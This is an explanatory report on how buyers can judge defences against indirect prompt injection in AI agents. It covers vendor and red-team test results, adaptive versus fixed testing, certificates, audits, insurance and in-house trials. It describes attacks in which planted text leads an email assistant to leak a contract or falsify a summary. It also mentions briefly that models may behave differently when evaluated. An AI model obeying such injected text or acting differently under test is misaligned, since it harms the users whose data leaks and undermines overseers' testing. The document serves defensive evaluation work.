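Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. The next day, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, said he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

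On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs in three batches of five.

Both results can be correct, because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. Willison later agreed with a reader that it is not a classic prompt injection, so it may not even belong to the category that Trajectory Labs tested. A result of zero in 720 runs leaves some statistical uncertainty, and the margin of error does not account for kinds of attack missing from the sample. Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and that the real boundary is isolating the agent and controlling its network access. The original announcement had also warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

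A more basic weakness of the commissioned test is that Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 runs if that average covers the same three models. These runs were in effect the baseline, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to stop.

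The test gives better evidence about a competitor's product. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with full access, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's Auto-review on. That is a reduction of about 69%, measured on attacks that worked without the safeguard. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

Other tests provide stronger evidence for auto mode. In a browser test in the Opus 5 system card, attacks from professional red-teamers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, and in 0.08% with auto mode on. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier directly and told Anthropic which attacks had worked. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The miss rate fell from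 12% to 7%. Two rounds are far from a sustained attack, but the second did test whether the fixes worked on new attacks.

### Why adaptive results are hard to compare

Critics of adaptive testing can draw much of their case from the studies that used it. Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers may not be comparable across defences, because they used different benchmarks and chose an attack to suit each defence. They tested whether a defence could be broken and deliberately did not study how hard it was to break. Difficulty matters more to a buyer, because if a sufficiently determined attacker can beat every product on a shortlist, a test without limits won't help the buyer choose between them.

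A product that survives may also have faced weak attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and participants could choose which models to spend time on. They could also learn a trick on one model and reuse it on another. In a product test, attackers would therefore be better prepared for the last product than for the first. A laboratory can't check the result just by rerunning a human contest, because the contestants now know what works.

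Even the same attacker may not test two products equally hard. If a detector returns a confidence score, the attacker can see how close each attempt came. If a rule holds outgoing mail for approval, the attacker may learn only that the mail didn't leave. The detector is then easier to study, which doesn't necessarily mean it protects customers less well. Tests of the models themselves are also hard to compare because, as VentureBeat points out, the leading developers report injection results on different benchmarks.

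Another objection is that the attackers in these tests have it too easy. Gray Swan's contestants could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Anthropic calls its own set-up "deliberately permissive" and argues that real attackers usually don't know the deployment and risk detection with every attempt. Detection can make a large difference. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, and half of the failures raise an alarm that leads someone to shut the attacker out. The chance of success before that happens is

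0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 4%

An attacker with unlimited unnoticed attempts would almost certainly succeed. But an attacker who practises on a purchased copy of the product raises no alarms at the target, and one who sends the same message to 100 companies needs only one attempt at each. The objection is therefore strongest for services that attackers can't buy or imitate, and weak for a guardrail on general sale.

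Fixed tests are also useful while they are new. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a vendor's benchmark with cases prepared in advance, found attack success rates from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. A spread that wide is useful to a buyer even if a better attacker would raise every rate. Many real attackers also copy known attacks, and Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against them. The evidence supports requiring adaptive attacks in a serious test, but not using them alone.

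### What a fixed attack budget can fix

A tester can make adaptive results more comparable by giving the attackers the same budget for each product. The test then measures how much effort it takes to break each product, which can differ even if all of them can be broken. In the following invented example, attackers try to steal the contract in 40 versions of the email scenario, and the tester counts how many versions they have broken at each point.

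| Attempts allowed per scenario | Broken with product A | Broken with product B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| 10 | 6 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| 100 | 31 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| 1,000 | 38 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

Product A would score higher on a test that allows one attempt per scenario. Product B is the better choice for a company that expects someone to target it, because attackers who learn how product A works can defeat it in almost every scenario. A single score would not show this difference, however many attempts the test allowed.

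A tester can set the attacker's budget in attempts, working hours or money. Attempts are easy to count and to hold equal, but counting them ignores the difference between a script and an expert who thinks for a day before each attempt. Working hours capture that effort, though they make a product that responds slowly look more secure. Money can cover both labour and computing, and it is closest to what a real attacker has to decide. However, a budget set in money goes out of date quickly because the same sum buys a stronger automated attacker each year. A careful tester would cap one of these and report the other two.

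The attackers should also start with the same information about every product and attack the products in random order. Gray Swan's competition hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers. Hiding a security product's identity would be harder, because a distinctive block message can reveal it.

Attackers with equal budgets can still differ in skill. A laboratory could first have its attackers try to break an unprotected agent and a well-known open-source guardrail, so that readers can judge the attackers' skill. If they struggle even against those, their failure to break a commercial product is only weak evidence that the product is secure.

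A budget also doesn't make a human contest repeatable, although the laboratory can save the successful attacks and replay them against every product. The saved attacks then form a new fixed test set, which loses value once vendors have seen it. Replaying also disadvantages any product that the attackers used to develop the attacks. Anthropic says its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable with the others because contestants had attacked that model to produce the test material. A tester could test each product without the attacks that people developed against it, but each product would then get a slightly different test.

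## The case for certificates, audits and insurance, and what certification has cost

An expert could learn a lot from a careful adaptive test, but most buyers are not experts, and many will never read the report. Someone buying a kettle looks for a safety mark instead of reading the electrical test results. They trust the mark because a specialist checked the design and has a reputation to lose if the kettle catches fire. Supporters of certification want something similar for products that protect agents.

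Supporters of certification also argue that test results can go out of date quickly, because a result describes the product on the day of the test and a guardrail vendor may retrain its detector every week. An auditor can check whether the vendor tests each update before release and how fast it responds when someone reports a way around the product. These practices may last longer than any test score stays accurate. An insurer also has a financial reason to assess the risk carefully, since it loses money if it gets the risk wrong.

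The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) made this case when it launched in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company pointed to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, to UL, the appliance-testing laboratory that grew out of the insurance industry, and to the crash-test standards that car insurers built. Its co-founder Rune Kvist noted that independent bodies, not Toyota, do the crash testing.

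### How a product certificate works

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Governments rely on it when they buy firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the American scheme worked. If the vendor of the email assistant's guardrail had applied, the process would have gone like this:

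1. The vendor writes a security target. This document describes the product's security functions and the environment it is meant for. The vendor can also promise to meet a protection profile, which is a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.
2. The vendor chooses an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. The level sets how much analysis and testing the product gets, so a higher level means closer checking and not necessarily stronger protection.
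3. The vendor picks and pays an accredited commercial laboratory, which studies the documentation and tests the product against the security target.
4. The national scheme reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. In the United States this is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), run by the National Security Agency. NIAP publishes a validation report, while the laboratory's own report stays confidential.

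By February 2006, 22 countries recognised certificates up to level 4, so a vendor could pay for one evaluation and sell in all of them.

A certificate means that the product met the claims in its security target. If a guardrail's security target covers only what the user types, the product can be certified without being tested on an email containing malicious instructions. GAO found that vendors could also narrow the target during the evaluation by withdrawing a function in which the laboratory had found flaws. They then had to fix only the flaws in the remaining functions. A buyer who reads the security target can spot such gaps, but certificates are supposed to help people who don't read the documents.

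The evaluations did find problems. NIAP officials told GAO that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes, and six of the seven vendors GAO visited said the process had improved how they develop products. Of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit. But nobody could say how much safer the products had become. NIAP had not collected data on flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a prominent critic of Common Criteria, told the trade magazine GCN (2007) that evaluation had some benefit but was not cost-effective.

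### What certificates cost and how they age

In the American scheme's early years, laboratories reported that a level 2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while a level 4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors also needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could start, so a certificate could take from ten months to two and a half years.

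Products changed in the meantime, and ten of the 18 agencies told GAO that the versions on the certified list were not the latest. Seven said the list lacked products they needed. A vendor could have each new version evaluated from scratch, or join a maintenance programme in which NIAP validated only the changes.

When a vendor fixes a security flaw in a certified product, the customer can either install the patch and run a version that nobody has certified, or keep the certified version and its known flaw. Customers face this choice more often with guardrails, because attackers' methods change quickly. If a vendor updates its detector every week, a version that spends a year in evaluation is about 52 updates old when it is certified. The agent's behaviour can also change without an update to the guardrail, for example when the model's provider releases a new version.

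NIAP (2023) says its newer approach, in which laboratories evaluate products against protection profiles, is faster, cheaper and more predictable. Some of the saving may come from doing less testing. In slides from 2017, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI noted that the form of Common Criteria used mainly in Britain and the United States omits robustness tests, while most European schemes still rely on them. These tests examine how well a product withstands attack, so they matter more to a guardrail buyer than any other part of the evaluation.

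Antivirus certification is quicker, but its price can be hard to find. Virus Bulletin, which runs the VB100 certificate for Windows security software, published no price list in 2024. It told vendors to get in touch and said its pricing model "follows the value generated for your business". Outsiders therefore can't tell what a VB100 certificate costs or whether two vendors paid the same for it.

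Other certifiers publish their fees. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords, charges members $12,000 and others $18,000 to certify a biometric component, according to its *Biometric Certification Fees*. A "delta" certificate, for a changed version, costs members $3,250 and others $4,875. A guardrail vendor could afford similar fees if it recertified after each major release, but weekly recertification would cost about $169,000 a year even at the members' rate.

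VB100 certificates stay more current than Common Criteria ones because Virus Bulletin tests every participating product once a quarter. A product that fails one test can keep its certificate if it passes the next. To pass in 2024, a product had to detect at least 75% of the malicious files and wrongly flag at most 0.05% of the clean ones. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 certification*, a product in 2021 had to detect at least 99.5% of the samples from an industry list of malware in circulation, with at most 0.01% false positives. The test files differed, so the newer test isn't necessarily easier. But a buyer who sees only the logo can't tell which standard applied, or whether the product detected 76% of the files or all of them.

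### Evaluation on a fixed budget

France has tried to limit the cost of certification by capping the evaluation work in advance. Its first-level security certificate, CSPN, began as an experiment in 2008. ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023) allows 25 person-days of work within eight weeks. Evaluators get ten more days if the product's security depends on cryptography, and ANSSI can adjust the total to between 15 and 60 days. At an assumed €1,200 a day, the standard evaluation would cost €30,000.

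The evaluators first check that the product does what its security target describes. They then look for vulnerabilities and judge how well the security functions resist attack. They also check that the product doesn't weaken the system it runs on. The vendor can't update the product during those eight weeks. The vendor also sees no results until ANSSI has validated them, which makes it harder to argue with the laboratory over each finding.

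According to ANSSI's yearly figures for 2016 to 2021, 151 projects ended with a certificate and 126 ended without one, a pass rate of about 55%. Some of the 126 may have been withdrawals or missed deadlines rather than technical failures. Even so, a certificate that almost half the applicants fail to get is stronger evidence for a buyer than one that nearly everybody gets. Buyers can't look up the failures, because ANSSI publishes reports only for certified products, and only if whoever ordered the evaluation agrees.

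Germany and the Netherlands have similar schemes, and the German one is called BSZ. EN 17640 is a European standard for fixed-time evaluation, and ANSSI's *Critères pour l’évaluation en vue d’une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) has an annex on how CSPN conforms to it.

A CSPN certificate still covers one exact version and expires after three years. The vendor can ask ANSSI to extend it to a changed version, but only within 24 months of certification. These terms would suit a product that changes once or twice a year. If a guardrail is updated weekly, the certified version would be only about eight versions behind at the end of an eight-week evaluation.

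However, ANSSI does not evaluate functions that analyse or detect things, such as application firewalls, file filters and intrusion detection, and this excludes the main function of most guardrails. It certifies only functions that it can judge against an established body of technical knowledge, and it examines detectors only as a possible way for attackers to get into the product. An evaluator could therefore check that a guardrail protects its own logs, but not whether it catches the stranger's message about the contract.

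The vendor might not even get a certificate for the logs. ANSSI refuses security targets that would mislead buyers, such as a firewall whose only evaluated function is the administrator's login. A control that holds outgoing mail for approval might have a better chance, since user access control is an eligible function. Vendors can also pay a laboratory to develop a method for a new kind of function and submit it to ANSSI for approval. The laboratory could start from AMTSO's guidelines for agent products, which already specify baseline runs and outcome categories. Without such a method, guardrail vendors can't get this relatively cheap certificate for the main thing they sell.

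### Certificates that mislead

Websites in the 2000s often displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular ones. The data came from the company SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems signed up to websites with new email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the sites' programs to check them for spyware.

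| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

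The condition for a useful certificate is simple. If *P*(seal | good) is the share of good sites that have the seal, a buyer should trust a site more for having it only if

*P*(seal | good) > *P*(seal | bad)

By Edelman's counts, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site less for displaying it. He attributes this to adverse selection, which Akerlof described in the market for used cars. A site with bad practices has a lot to gain from looking respectable, and a lenient certifier does little to keep it out. TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years.

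The study has weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, and SiteAdvisor did not measure what TRUSTe certified. In response, TRUSTe (2006) called its process rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification.

Both accounts could be accurate. One certified site had a privacy policy that allowed it to share visitors' addresses, and a test sign-up there led to 485 emails a week. The site may have kept to its policy, which is roughly what the seal covered, but most visitors probably took the seal to mean that the site would treat them decently. An "AI security" certificate for a guardrail could mislead buyers in the same way if the assessor examined only the product's data handling.

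The BBBOnLine privacy seal, from an American business association, required a more detailed check of each applicant. Its result in the table looks much better, though three bad sites are too few for a firm conclusion. The programme had a backlog and had issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants. A strict certificate for guardrails could face the same difficulty if vendors can get an easier one elsewhere.

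Government-backed schemes can also go wrong. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, describe a card-payment terminal, the Ingenico i3300, that was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Such terminals must resist devices that record customers' PINs, but the researchers found this one trivial to tamper with. They were refused a copy of the certification report and couldn't find out which laboratory had done the evaluation.

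A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the result. The British banks' trade body, which ran the scheme, called such devices "evaluated" rather than "certified", a difference few shoppers or shopkeepers would have noticed. Even where the government does review the results, its main threat against a careless laboratory is to withdraw its licence, and Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which that had happened.

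In another of their cases, the certificate was genuine but didn't cover the part that failed. The IBM 4758, a device that stores banks' cryptographic keys, had the highest available certificate for tamper resistance. The evaluation had not covered the software that banks ran on it, and researchers found a way to extract the keys through that software without touching the protected hardware. An agent has many parts that can fail in a similar way. If an email assistant also reads calendar invitations, a certified scanner that checks only incoming mail wouldn't stop an attack hidden in an invitation.

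Murdoch and colleagues trace the problem to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense, which distinguished certifying a design from certifying an installation. Common Criteria certifies designs. The 1970 report also called for inspectors to examine the equipment on site and the procedures of the organisation that ran it, and to repeat the certification periodically.

### Audits and certificates for agents

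Companies can now point to two standards when customers ask about their AI. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how the organisation assesses risks. An auditor examines those procedures but does not test the product by attacking it. A guardrail vendor with excellent procedures could earn this certificate and still sell a detector that misses most poisoned emails.

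AIUC-1, the standard AIUC launched for AI agents, combines an audit with simulated attacks. According to the certification company LRQA, the audit covers a certified organisation's policies, controls and technical safeguards, and its agents must undergo thousands of attacks every quarter, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. LRQA names the software companies UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters of the standard. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also combines adversarial testing with a structured audit.

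AIUC-1 therefore covers both the organisation's procedures and a working product, the agent. If the maker of the email assistant passes, the result reflects the combined effect of the model's refusals, the assistant's permissions and any guardrail. This is what someone buying a complete assistant needs to know, but it doesn't help much with choosing a guardrail unless the testers also do baseline runs to separate out the guardrail's effect.

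Quarterly testing also reduces the problem of old certificates. According to the notes for *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, quarterly updates keep the standard in step with new threats. The notes add that the certificate can't become a formality, because an agent either passes thousands of attacks or doesn't. Both guests have a commercial interest in the standard, and the argument omits the pass mark. If one attack in a thousand succeeds, 5,000 attacks will produce about five stolen contracts, and a buyer would want to know whether that counts as a pass. Unless the attacks adapt to the agent, they also have the limits of any fixed test set.

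### What an insurer's money adds

Neither TRUSTe nor BBBOnLine had to pay when a certified site turned out to be bad. In its terms, TRUSTe told visitors not to rely on its certifications. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes, and insurance achieves something similar by contract. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs became the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and the policy covers the actions of the voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

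In principle, an insurer could give buyers a better signal than any certificate. Suppose a stolen contract costs a company $500,000, and the insurer puts the chance of a theft within a year at 4% with guardrail A and 1% with guardrail B. The expected claims are then $20,000 a year with A and $5,000 with B. If the insurer charges customers with B about $15,000 less, buyers learn which product is safer and roughly how much more to pay for it, without reading a test report.

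The insurer still has to find out that the figures are 4% and 1%. With 100 customers on each product, it would expect four claims in a year from one group and one from the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. By the time it has several years of claims, both products will have changed many times. Thefts that nobody notices also never lead to a claim. The insurer therefore needs tests as much as the buyer does, although it has more money and expertise to commission and interpret them.

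Fire and car insurance are an imperfect model for insuring AI agents, because attackers study guardrails and look for ways around them. Claims are also more likely to arrive together than claims for house fires in different towns, since a new attack that beats a popular guardrail could work against all its customers within days. The insurer could protect itself with low payment limits and exclusions, but the buyer would then have to read the policy as carefully as a test report. An insurer that finds technical testing too expensive might also base its prices on a questionnaire about the customer's procedures, and the premium would then be little evidence of how well the guardrail works.

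A policy like ElevenLabs' also differs from a guarantee by the guardrail's vendor because it covers what the agents do, whichever component failed. A guardrail buyer would get more direct evidence of the product's quality if the vendor had to buy insurance against attacks the product misses, because a vendor with a poor detector should then pay higher premiums.

### Legal action against false claims

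When a certificate or a sales claim is false, a consumer protection agency can take action. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of failing more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the yearly rechecks it had promised for certified companies. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive said it had carried out most of the reviews. The final order forbids the company from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015).

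Such a case tests whether an organisation kept a specific promise, not its product or its procedures in general. The FTC had to establish only whether TRUSTe had rechecked certified websites as promised, not how well those websites protected privacy. Even that took until 2015, nine years after the first missed recheck. A guardrail vendor that promised to retest its product every month and didn't would be open to a similar case. A case would be harder to build on Lakera's "market-leading accuracy", which is too vague to check, or on CrowdStrike's 99%, which may accurately report the company's internal benchmark.

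## The case for testing in the buyer's own deployment

A certificate or laboratory score describes a product used with the model, agent software, tools and permissions that the laboratory chose. A buyer who changes any of them may get a different result, so some people conclude that buyers have to test products on their own agents. They also tend to prefer limits that a buyer can inspect, such as a rule on who may receive attachments, to detectors that a buyer has to trust.

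Only a trial of the buyer's own assistant covers its content, its model and instructions, and its permissions. The number of attacks a detector misses depends on the language and type of content it scans. How many of the missed attacks the agent carries out depends on the model and its instructions, and the damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the email assistant can't open the contracts folder, a stranger whose message gets past both the detector and the model still doesn't get a contract.

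### How much results depend on the setting

In Gray Swan's competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when it used ordinary tools and 16.2% when it operated a computer through its screen. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 0.6% and 1.1%. The researchers warn against treating such rates as measures of a model's security in real deployments.

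The position of the injection can matter even more. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested an agent that called several tools in sequence, with an injection planted in the output of one of them. Over 20 scenarios, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 60% depending on which tool's output contained the injection. The models tested were small and older, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

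Results also depend on what the attacker wants. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports adaptive attacks on browser agents in 1,024 tasks. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attackers succeeded in 41% of the tasks where they only had to change the agent's answer and 8% of those where they had to change something in an application. The first number is the relevant one for a company whose assistant only writes summaries, but a company whose assistant can make payments needs both.

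How well guardrails work also depends on the setting. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, found that classifiers built for chat safety did poorly on injections in the material an agent reads while working. Good results on chat prompts are therefore weak evidence that a product will protect an email assistant.

The consultancy ML6 tested four guardrails in Dutch, which most public benchmarks don't cover. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) describes testing products at their default or near-default settings on about 80,000 prompts, 37% of them harmful.

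| Product | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 32.7% | 6.9% |
| Azure | 63.8% | 10.9% |
| Cisco | 84.3% | 8.9% |
| Google | 84.6% | 15.5% |

ML6 ranked Cisco first for its balance of the two measures. ML6 builds AI systems for clients, and Sendín's biography mentions industry collaborations with organisations including Cisco.

AWS detected more attacks than Azure in the tests by Li and colleagues and by NeuralTrust, but about half as many as Azure in ML6's test. It is unclear whether the language caused this reversal, because ML6 ran no English version and the attacks and settings also differed from those in the earlier tests. The result is still enough reason for a Dutch company not to rely on the earlier ranking.

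The false positive rates are harder to apply. At these rates, if the email assistant handles 10,000 messages a day and ten are attacks, Google's product would catch about eight of them and raise about 1,550 false alarms. AWS's would catch three and raise about 690. ML6 deliberately included ambiguous prompts, so ordinary mail would probably cause fewer false alarms, but the company has to run its own mail through the product to find out how many.

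### What governments advise

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning by David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training can make a model less likely to follow injected instructions, but there may never be a complete fix.

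David C, a technical director at the NCSC, therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker could use every tool the agent has, and to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code that limits what the system can do and always gives the same answer to the same input. The post recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't open the company's contracts, so the assistant shouldn't be able to open them while it handles the stranger's message. This would stop the theft, but it would also stop the assistant from looking up a contract to answer a customer's routine question.

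According to the post, security products can reduce the risk, but buyers should beware of any vendor that claims its product can "stop" prompt injection, and look for vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk.

On 1 May 2026 six agencies from five countries, including the NCSC, issued more detailed advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. They advise organisations to try agents in a sandbox first, then extend their access in stages. They also advise checking permissions at every action, because an attacker can exploit an approval that the system checked only at start-up. The agencies also recommend injection filters as one of several overlapping layers of defence.

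Taken literally, the first recommendation would keep the email assistant out of any mailbox that holds contracts, which many companies would find too strict. The agencies illustrate their advice with hypothetical scenarios and give no test results, so a buyer can't tell how much each measure helps. They also say that existing evaluations vary by scenario and only partly reflect real deployments, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". This supports testing locally, but it also limits how much a buyer can expect from a local test.

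### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards and technology institute, announced a mathematical proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* the month before. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

In the preprint, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

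1. Take the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. For a prompt *x* in this set, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some *x*. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts one, and output that *x*.
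4. This search program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*. For *n* = 1,000,000, storing *n* takes about 20 bits.
5. For a large enough *n*, the search program is therefore shorter than *n* bits and outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified. So the checker can't verify any such statement.

The argument shows that every checker has truths it can't verify. This doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that every guardrail can be evaded by some prompt. The unverifiable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. The prompt also comes from the set that the policy already blocks. No prompt would get past a guardrail that blocked everything, though such a guardrail would be useless. If the assistant can't send anything outside the company, no wording of the stranger's message will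 make it send the contract there.

The theorem's conclusion is probably right for detectors that leave an agent useful, even without the theorem, because Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they attacked. Vassilev's practical advice is also sound without it: to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and limit the damage when one succeeds. For a buyer, this means paying for repeated tests as well as the first one.

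### Limits that a buyer can check

Two papers from 2025 describe designs that limit the damage. CaMeL, by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, splits the work between two models. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program, for example to fetch the morning's mail, summarise each message and draft replies. The other model reads the messages but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it.

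The stranger's instructions reach only the model without tools, so they can't add a step that fetches the contract. If the program tried to send a contract to an outside address, the software would check the attempt against its policy and block it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes several designs based on a similar principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In one design, the agent chooses its full list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. In another, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. Each design makes the agent less flexible.

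*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader move between 2024 and 2026 towards enforcing security outside the model. Several systems that do this reportedly stop almost all attacks on one benchmark. However, limiting an agent's actions doesn't protect its answers. The stranger's message could still make the assistant state falsely in its summary that a manager has approved an invoice, and *BrowseSafe++* suggests that such attacks are often easier than attacks that have to change something.

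A buyer can check a limit on outgoing mail without a model or any attacks, by calling the mail tool directly. Suppose the rule depends on three things:

- the recipient: inside the company, outside it, or a mailing list with outside members
- the attachment: none, ordinary or confidential
- the user's approval: none, valid, or given for a different message

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, which a tester can try in an afternoon. Ordinary code gives the same result every time, so one call per combination is enough, whereas a model's rare failures may take hundreds of runs to appear. The tester should also read the rule, in case it treats two outside addresses differently.

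The 27 calls test only the mail tool. The tester also has to check whether the assistant could get the contract out another way, such as through a file-sharing link or a calendar invitation. The tester can also switch off the software that enforces the rule and see whether outgoing mail stops. The buyer can automate all these checks and repeat them after every update.

### Running a trial

Buyers still need to test detectors with attacks, because nobody can list every message a detector might have to scan. A buyer might start with two or three workflows in which the agent reads content from outsiders and has access to something valuable.

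The test copy should have the same model, instructions and permissions as the real assistant, but synthetic secrets. The tools can be fake, as in *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks. No tool call there changes a real network, but the system records the tool, its arguments, the defence's decision and the final action. The fake contract should look real, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models may behave differently during an evaluation.

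The tester then plants injections where an outsider could put them, such as in a message body or a shared document. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan required this of every injection. It also makes sense to vary how early in the task the agent encounters the injection.

Ready-made attacks are available, but they may not work against the buyer's model. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked against a Qwen model but against none of the closed-source models in their study. A buyer whose assistant runs on one of those closed models could plant all 95, see no thefts and wrongly credit the guardrail. The buyer would catch this mistake by first running the attacks with the product off, as AMTSO requires.

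The tester should change one thing at a time to find out what caused a difference. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) does this with 14 models. One set-up should use a free alternative to the product, such as stronger instructions to the agent. These were the most effective single defence tested in *INFUSE*, although their effect on ordinary work varied between models.

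The trial also needs legitimate tasks that resemble attacks. *NetInjectBench* includes approved network changes, which a good defence should let through. The buyer can also run a week of ordinary mail through the detector with blocking switched off and count the alarms.

Scoring needs some care. In *第二週回顧* (Chinese for "Week Two Review"), the developer Eric (2026) describes running ten attack scenarios five times each on a small summarising application. In one run, the model refused the attack but quoted the attacker's marker text in its refusal. A script that searched only for the marker would have counted the refusal as a successful attack.

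The invented results below are for 100 attempts to steal the contract, 100 attempts to falsify the summary and 100 ordinary tasks per set-up.

| Set-up | Contract stolen | Summary falsified | Ordinary tasks finished without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No product | 31 | 44 | 97 |
| Stronger instructions | 22 | 35 | 93 |
| Detector | 9 | 13 | 92 |
| Rule on outgoing mail | 0 | 44 | 81 |
| Detector and rule | 0 | 13 | 77 |

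If the company mainly worries about its contracts, the rule is enough, as long as users will accept more approval requests. If managers approve payments based on the summaries, the company needs the detector as well. The company couldn't make this choice from a laboratory's ranking of detectors, because the right choice depends on how it uses the assistant.

### Where private trials fall short

Small companies may not have anyone who can run such a trial. At an assumed €1,200 a day, ten days of a specialist's time would cost €12,000, possibly more than a small company pays for the guardrail. Computing costs are rarely an obstacle, since the 460 trials in the study of injection position cost less than $0.36 in total. A company that can't afford a full trial can still check its permission limits and count false alarms on its own mail.

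Weak attacks are a more serious problem because they can mislead even a careful buyer. *BrowseSafe++* first ran its original injections unchanged, then let an attacker revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task.

| Model | Original injections | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% |

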